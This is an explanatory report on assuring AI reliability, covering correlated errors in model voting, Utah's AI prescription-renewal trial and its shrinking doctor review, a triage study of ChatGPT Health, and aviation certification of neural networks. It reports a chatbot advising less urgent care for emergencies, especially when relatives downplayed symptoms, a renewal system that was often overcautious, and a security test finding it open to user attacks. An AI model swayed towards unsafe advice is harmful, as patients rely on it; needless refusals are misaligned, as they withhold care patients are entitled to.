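The vote cuts the error rate from 5 to 0.7 per cent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether errors really are independent, using 27 versions of a program written separately from the same requirements. According to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this program, the assumption of independent errors "does not hold".

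Separate programmers can make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and because they all read the same ambiguous requirements. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a share ρ of cases the three versions are all right or all wrong together, while in the rest their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05ρ + 0.007(1 − ρ)

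| Share of cases where all three succeed or fail together | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

Adding voters doesn't solve the problem. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between two versions' errors. When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters is equivalent to only two independent ones, by the formula for effective runs in repeated tests.

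Independence is also hard to demonstrate. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to support that figure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

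Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, made more similar errors.

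Using different models still helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested voting among programs written by twelve models. Voting achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. In groups of three, every model did better with other models than with copies of itself.

Asking one model three times is therefore the weakest form of voting. It helps when errors come from unlucky sampling. If the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a refund request, a majority vote of three runs lowers that to 2.8 per cent. But if it misreads the request 90 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 97 per cent of the time, so the vote makes the assistant more consistent but less likely to follow its instructions.

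Amazon's checks have the same difficulty. With one translation, they approved 4.8 per cent of the wrong answers. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on only about one wrong answer in 9,000. In the test, requiring agreement still let through 10 of 558 wrong answers. The translating models may have made the same mistakes, and they all relied on the same uncorrected rules, so one faulty rule could cause errors in all three translations.

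### Delay and rules that resist formal logic

Checks on prose are slow. Amazon's take 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues, and need the complete reply, so a customer can't start reading while the model is still writing. An answer that passes only after three rewrites needs four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, plus the rewriting time. That might be acceptable for a mortgage enquiry but not for a question about opening hours. To reduce delays, the shop could check only replies that mention money. Comparing a refund with an order takes only a database lookup, which is usually too quick for a customer to notice.

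Wrongly blocking answers also does more harm in some products than in others. A bank may prefer to send most answers to staff if one false statement about a loan could bring a lawsuit. A shop that bought an assistant to reduce its staff's work would gain little from it if most correct answers were blocked. To reduce the problem, AWS introduced a tool in June 2026 that rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations come back as ambiguous (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

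Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rules that can't be written as code: rules about tone, bans on invented information, instructions to follow a sequence of steps in conversation, and rules that need common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to decide what counts as asking. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then also block it for a passenger who wrote "I want something for the delay".

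"Never promise a refund" is also a rule about meaning, so neither code nor a language model can catch every breach. The shop could instead write a few fixed messages about refunds and let the assistant choose only among those. Customers would find the assistant less helpful, and it might still pick the wrong message, but the shop could check in advance that none of the possible replies promises a refund.

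## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

An AI system that renews prescriptions can harm a patient if it makes a mistake, whereas the shop's refund agent would lose money. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to allow such a system, made by the health technology company Doctronic. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but the plan is to reduce their role until they check only a sample.

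Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, but its heading still includes the word "draft".

### What the system may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. The system may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

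According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, often because they can be addictive), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But it includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

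The list also included flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and several drugs that prevent blood clots. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards objected to some of these. In May the Office proposed removing flecainide and asking patients on three of the anti-clotting drugs about bleeding, planned operations and painkillers before each refill. Any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

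The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, records that one drug has since come off the list but does not name the drug.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Under the agreement, her request goes through six steps:

1. *Identity.* She opens an account, acknowledges that she is dealing with an AI system and proves who she is through an outside identity service.
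2. *Old prescription.* She photographs her pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the label and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, the process stops.
3. *Pharmacy record.* Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, which holds records of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a doctor.
4. *Interview.* A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and any other medicines or supplements she takes.
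5. *Decision.* The AI system compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor.
6. *Pharmacy.* The software sends an approved renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

A language model conducts the interview, and another checks the conversation afterwards. Fixed rules can handle the identity check, the comparison of doses and the list of permitted drugs. The agreement doesn't explain how the system decides whether to renew a prescription. It describes a "multi-agent AI system", which could combine language models with ordinary code.

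Each renewal costs $4, and patients get a free video consultation if the system turns down their request, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

### How doctors' review shrinks

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
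| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Published accounts disagree on the details. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, not the first 250 patients overall. Reviewing only 250 patients across 192 drugs would give doctors very few cases of most drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires checking every case.

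The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report before review is relaxed, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which runs a second renewal trial. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2 per cent. In phase three, doctors would miss most individual errors. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are unsafe. A 5 per cent sample has about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 per cent sample about a 41 per cent chance. Such samples can reveal a rising error rate over several months, but a patient may finish a 30-day supply before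 anyone reviews the renewal.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and refusals, agreement rates, complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but no particular error rate or injury stops the trial automatically.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. An outside security test had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate attacks by users. The Office replied that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

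The trial was still in phase one in about August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to a year, so Doctronic would have needed an extension to continue past October.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Utah promised not to discipline Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The promise also covers a doctor who is named on the renewals but has no contact with the patient. So by phase three, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case.

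Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic tried to limit it in its terms of service. The Office found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides list updated terms among the changes to the trial.

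Courts have not yet decided whether a company in Doctronic's position has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, according to Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI system.

A state also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled it won't intervene.

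### What agreement with doctors proves

Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, whose authors include both of the company's founders. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan did so in 99.2 per cent. When Utah announced the renewal service, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time.

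The study tested urgent care rather than renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong with a patient and how to treat it, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to check whether a drug the patient may have taken for years is still safe and useful. A system could do well at urgent care and still fail to notice that a patient's kidney function has declined since her last prescription.

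Fierce Healthcare has since reported more relevant figures from the trial's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Neither the 91 nor the 97 per cent figure would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

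The review method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the system. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. The method also relied on Doctronic's own doctors as reviewers, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI system had collected. The woman on lisinopril might have started taking ibuprofen, and she may not think to mention it. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, strain the kidneys. The doctor would see the same incomplete answers as the system and probably agree with the system. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

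The system's rate of agreement with doctors can also be high because most requests are safe. If 97 in 100 were safe to renew, a program that approved everything would agree with a careful doctor 97 per cent of the time, yet it would approve all three unsafe requests. Doctronic's system doesn't approve everything, but a better test would include many requests that doctors know to be unsafe and count how many it approves. The measures in the trial agreement also don't cover whether the system gives the same answer when a request is repeated or reworded.

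In most of its known errors, the system was too cautious. When it referred a case for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right 69 per cent of the time and too cautious the other 31 per cent. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help patients, but the new version would need new tests, especially of how often it approves unsafe requests.

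### Missed problems and missed doses

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had heard about the trial only after its launch, called for it to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find a new drug interaction, and that patients who renew without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call.

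The state's own memorandum provides some of the best evidence for the critics. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, so a stopped prescription may still look active. The Office accepts that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system is for. Even a complete record may not be enough. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that, unlike a pharmacist, the system can't measure a patient's blood pressure before it renews lisinopril.

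Supporters reply that patients without a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

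Ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's description suggests. According to the Office, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, in some cases 30 days' worth, without the prescriber's approval. Doctronic's interview might well be more thorough than either process.

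The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), sent a day after the board's letter, argued that phase one was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That is a good answer for phase one, provided the doctors don't start approving requests out of habit, but the board mainly objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment, which come later.

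The Office also decided against requiring full health records, because this would exclude many of the patients with the worst access to care. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free remote appointment, and ask those who decline why. Patients with the least documented histories would then face the greatest risk of a missed problem. It is still unknown whether the benefits outweigh that risk, since the Office had no robust evidence of benefits in its three-month update.

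### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A health chatbot that anyone can ask about any symptom has a much harder task. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* the following month, tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

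Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. They compared the resulting 960 replies with doctors' judgements.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it advised some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

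When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation rose almost twelvefold, and the change was usually towards less urgent care. Each version got only one reply, so any single change might have been random, but random variation wouldn't lead to less urgent care so consistently.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Real users can answer follow-up questions, which might reveal the danger. Like AuthorizationBench's 19 per cent, the 52 per cent figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, and newer models may do better. But people often play down their symptoms, so a system that gives urgent medical advice needs to allow for this.

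### Why a renewal is easier to bound

The system can only renew an existing prescription or pass the case to a doctor. A clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, and software can check both against a pharmacy record. By contrast, ChatGPT Health users can describe any medical complaint in their own words, and there is often no earlier decision or record to check the answer against.

Referring doubtful cases to a doctor also works better for renewals than for emergencies. If the woman on lisinopril asks a week before her tablets run out, a doctor has time to look at her case. An emergency leaves much less time, and a chatbot that sent every doubtful case to hospital would overwhelm emergency departments. Referral still isn't completely safe for renewals, because someone who has already run out of an anti-clotting drug may be in danger while waiting.

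These limits restrict what the system can do, but they don't ensure that it judges correctly whether the drug still suits the patient. A renewal for the right person, drug and dose can pass every fixed check and still be wrong because of something the patient didn't mention. The choice of drugs therefore matters a lot, since a mistaken renewal of an allergy tablet will probably do little harm, while one of flecainide could be fatal.

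Utah has already moved on to decisions with fewer of these limits. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a trial by Nolla Health, which began in September and lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. Because the system has no earlier prescription to rely on, Nolla allows it to choose only from topical treatments approved in advance and excludes severe cases. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 daily after the system has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample.

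## Aircraft certification and language models

Utah let Doctronic's system start renewing prescriptions while doctors were still measuring how often it was wrong, and set no error rate that would end the trial. Aviation regulators want evidence of reliability before an aircraft carries passengers. They also require any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

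Nobody can show that a language model meets that target. But many jobs in aviation carry much less risk than flying the aircraft, and some need far less evidence.

### How airborne software gets approved

Engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. They classify each failure's effect as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. The class determines how strictly they must develop the software, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those that don't affect safety. DO-178C, the standard that manufacturers in the United States and Europe follow, sets out the work for each level.

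Suppose an aircraft needs a warning that sounds if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write the code:

if altitude < 500 and gear_up: sound_warning()

At level A, every requirement must trace to code and tests, and all code must trace back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Reviewers object to code without a requirement, even if it works.

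The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The line above needs three tests, which check that the warning sounds when the aircraft is low with the gear up, but not when it is high with the gear up or low with the gear down.

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to the failure of a whole system, such as the flight controls. Engineers can estimate failure rates for parts that wear out and add backups. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

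Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake gives the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, including on a backup computer running the same program. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software. Level A means the developers followed the strictest process, which regulators accept in place of a measured rate.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been caused by a failure in software certified under this standard. However, certification checks code against requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, working as its requirements specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

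### Why a trained network fits badly

Suppose the manufacturer wants a neural network that recognises runways in camera images. The program that runs the network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that training sets. No weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain".

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the links between requirements and design as "broken" for such systems. It concludes that manufacturers can't extend the existing guidance on tracing software to a trained network. They also can't easily list the ways the network might fail, because they may have no way to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

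Measures of how much of the code the tests run also lose their value. The program runs nearly every line to process a single photograph, so one test can cover almost all the code and reveal very little about how the program will handle the next photograph.

Non-determinism is one reason given for the difficulty of certifying language models. Zietsman points out that a model that samples its output can't pass a test that requires the same result twice. *WG-114*, a web page from the European standards group EUROCAE, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

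But identical outputs on every run wouldn't solve the certification problem. The FAA already treats a network that stops learning before it enters service as a fixed, deterministic algorithm, and still finds the current software guidance inadequate for it. Such a network could mistake the same wet road for a runway every time. Engineers also couldn't predict from reproducible arithmetic alone what the network would do with an image they hadn't tried.

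A language model makes this harder because people can type almost anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. No programmer turns the system prompt into code, even though it may look like a list of requirements.

Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the prompt itself. Prompt writers would have to state what counts as success, how people will check the results and what changes would make the prompt invalid. In a companion study, he found that 37 per cent of the prompts he examined fell below his own quality threshold. Clearer prompts would be easier to review and test, but a well-written prompt is not evidence that the model obeys it.

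Model updates are another obstacle because the FAA expects each new version of a trained system to go through safety assurance again. An aircraft maker therefore couldn't rely on a hosted model that its provider might replace within two months, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. It would need a copy that stays the same until the maker chooses to change it.

### What testing cannot establish

If manufacturers can't trace a network's behaviour to requirements, they might try to measure its failure rate directly. By the rule of three, they would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per billion hours. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy running day and night, or about 342 years with a thousand.

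Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to establish the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. The table applies the same arithmetic to regulators' limits for less serious failures.

| Failure | Software level | Highest rate per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 342,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |
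| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 125 days |

A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. With 100 copies, a manufacturer could finish testing a function whose failure would be major in about four months. The impossibility argument therefore applies only to an aircraft's most dangerous functions.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose testers start with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then see it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is roughly

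t / (t + x)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is only one in two. A fleet of 1,000 airliners would fly that many hours in about a day. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as the developers' record on earlier products, could raise confidence, but not nearly to the level needed for a one-in-a-billion target.

A test of a language model can take seconds, so this argument might seem not to apply to language models. If a model made one decision per flight hour, three billion test requests would correspond to three billion hours of flying. At one cent each, the requests would cost $30 million, which a large manufacturer could afford.

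Representative requests are hard to produce. They would have to reflect three billion hours of real flights, including rare combinations of weather, faults and crew errors that nobody has recorded. A simulator could miss these combinations because it contains only the conditions its designers thought of.

### Europe's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules that would replace some of the missing evidence. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels according to how much people hand over to them:

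- *Level 0* gathers or analyses information in the background.
- *Level 1* helps a person who makes the decision.
- *Level 2* can decide and act automatically while a person oversees it.
- *Level 3* operates with little or no human intervention.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

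In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that goes further than its proposed rules by adding level 3 systems and more kinds of AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper, explains that the draft covers language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. The draft is guidance and has no legal force.

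Under this approach, developers declare the conditions in which a system may operate, show that its training data represents them, and test it on new cases. The declared conditions replace tracing each output to a requirement. This suits a camera system, since ordinary software can check that it is daytime and that the aircraft is approaching a listed airport. It is much harder to check whether a pilot's question falls within the range that developers have tested.

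The blog post also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which a system shown to make flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Under the existing approach, manufacturers get no credit for accidents that a new system prevents.

### The AI Act's duties have no numbers

EASA's proposal responds to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate.

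The Act covers both job applications and machinery, so a single number would make little sense. But Levy and Perl point out that it also doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. Two companies could measure accuracy on different tests and both call their results appropriate, while an aircraft maker has to meet a limit someone else has set.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a negotiating text from March, would amend both the AI Act and the main aviation safety law.

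Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The Act instead requires lawmakers to take the article's duties into account when they write aviation rules, so aircraft makers will have to meet those duties as EASA's rules set them out.

### ED-324, a standard for trained networks

EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 they were still working through about 1,800 comments from an earlier vote and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. As of early December 2026 it is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December, and the working group is due to meet on 7 December.

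According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft, the standard's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Manufacturers can't use it for anything above level C. Its main test is whether a model's performance meets set thresholds, and it also includes requirements for data quality and the development process.

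A leading language model appears to fall outside this scope even if its weights stay fixed, because its developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, which SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover in a second edition. An aircraft maker would also struggle to document the quality of the training data, which belongs to another company and may include much of the public internet.

Small networks have better prospects. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center review research showing that machine learning can satisfy existing certification processes up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts as a likely first approval, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

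### Safety nets around small networks

Engineers can go beyond level C when they can check every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) with simplified versions of ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of possible encounters. One version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after a 180-fold reduction, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A small network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net corrects them in four steps:

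1. Engineers train the network to give the same advice as the table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare the answers.
3. They store each entry that it got wrong, with the correct advice, in a smaller table.
4. In flight, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

The best networks had three to five layers with about 50 to 100 nodes each and matched at least 97 per cent of the entries. For a table of a million entries, the safety net would store at most 30,000. The combined system gave the right advice for every entry. It took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents.

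A safety net relies on engineers having already found the network's errors, whereas the monitor in the Simplex architecture evaluates answers during flight. So the network must be deterministic, giving the same answers in the aircraft as it did in the exhaustive check, although determinism would achieve little without that check. If rounding on a different chip changed the order of two nearly tied pieces of advice, the network could make an error that isn't in the smaller table.

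The guarantee covers only the listed encounters, and real encounters can fall between them. The original table must also be correct. The complete tables for ACAS X are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

This method doesn't work for a language model that accepts free text, because nobody can list every input with its correct answer. A manufacturer could restrict the model to a few hundred fixed inputs and check every answer, but it could then store those answers and would no longer need the model.

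Researchers have also used solvers, like the one in Amazon's checks, to prove that a network's properties hold for whole ranges of inputs. They proved ten such properties of early collision-avoidance networks. But the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than any modern language model has.

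### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for networks too large to verify by proof. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must handle. Testers then estimate the failure rate without needing to see inside the model.

For a car's automatic braking system, testers would start with a photograph in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian. They would make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare, and record the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these figures follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if they never see it do so. They would repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

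The method could in principle apply to language models, since it needs only their inputs, outputs and confidence scores. But when researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the figures often didn't follow a bell curve. The estimates were still close (94.44 per cent, compared with a true figure of 94.61), but the mathematical guarantee no longer held.

An error of that size is also enormous beside a target of one in a billion. Levy and Perl write that developers can calculate in advance how many samples such a target needs. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average can stray by chance. For a margin t and a 1 per cent risk of error, it gives

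n = ln(100) / 2t²

If the margin t is as small as the target, 10⁻⁹, then n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 years at a billion tests a second. Counting runs without a failure would take only 4.6 billion runs for the same confidence, but it brings back the problem of making them representative.

The certificate looks more useful for modest targets. Separating the two decisions is valuable whatever the target, because it stops a developer from quietly choosing a failure rate that its own product already meets. But the braking system is only a worked example, and Levy and Perl say the method still needs a full trial on a real product. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

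### The FAA's cautious approach

The FAA wrote in 2024 that industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, so language models have no approved route to certification. The agency expects its general rules to work for trained systems that don't change in service, but wants new ways to show compliance. For now it handles each project individually and wants companies to gain experience with low-risk functions first. It considers systems that keep learning in flight a research topic.

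The FAA also objects to describing AI as a crew member, because a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a person would, and because people may lose track of who is responsible. It states that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA holds the designer responsible for the system's performance.

European and American rules may end up similar. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA belonged to the group that helped draft NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

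### Searching a maintenance manual

A mechanic might ask a language model how tightly to fasten a wheel nut. EASA's (2025) agenda for its AI conference includes a Lufthansa Group study of a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model.

Under current rules, EASA holds that a tool may need no approval of its own when people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

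The assistant should therefore show the mechanic the relevant page in the approved manual, and the mechanic should work from that page. Ordinary software can limit the search to manuals for that aircraft, so the model can't return the figure for a different version. The company should test the assistant on real questions and check whether mechanics actually open the manual.

Checking the page won't show a mechanic what the assistant left out. For example, the mechanic might read the correct tightening instructions but never see a separate warning to replace the nut after each use. Tests should count missing passages as well as wrong ones, and mechanics should still follow the complete procedure.

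### Advising a pilot

Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This would make it a level 1 system, but bad advice could still cause harm even if the pilot makes the decision.

Suppose a language model suggests where to land after an engine problem, and its advice is dangerous in 1 per cent of cases. If pilots catch 90 per cent of these mistakes, they will follow dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses. If crews consult the system once in 100 flight hours, they will follow dangerous advice once in 100,000 hours, which is at the limit for a major failure. If pilots catch only half of the mistakes, they will follow dangerous advice five times as often. If following the advice could cause a crash, even the lower rate would be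 10,000 times the allowed rate.

The manufacturer would therefore need evidence about both the model and the crew. It could give tired or rushed crews deliberately wrong advice in a simulator and measure how often they notice. It should also reword and repeat the same emergency to see whether the model's advice changes. Ordinary software could reject any airport that has too short a runway or is too far away for the remaining fuel, so fewer mistakes would reach the pilot.

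The rules don't yet provide a complete way to certify a language model for use in aircraft. EASA's proposal covers advice to pilots but not generative AI, and the first edition of ED-324 is unlikely to cover language models. The FAA could consider an individual project, but the applicant would have to develop much of the method. A small network that gives one kind of advice would have a better chance of being certified.

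### Commanding the aircraft

If a language model controlled an airliner's flight path, a wrong command could kill everyone on board. The function would need level A, which ED-324 excludes, and no practical amount of testing could show that the model meets the one-in-a-billion target. Neither regulator currently offers a way to certify this use.

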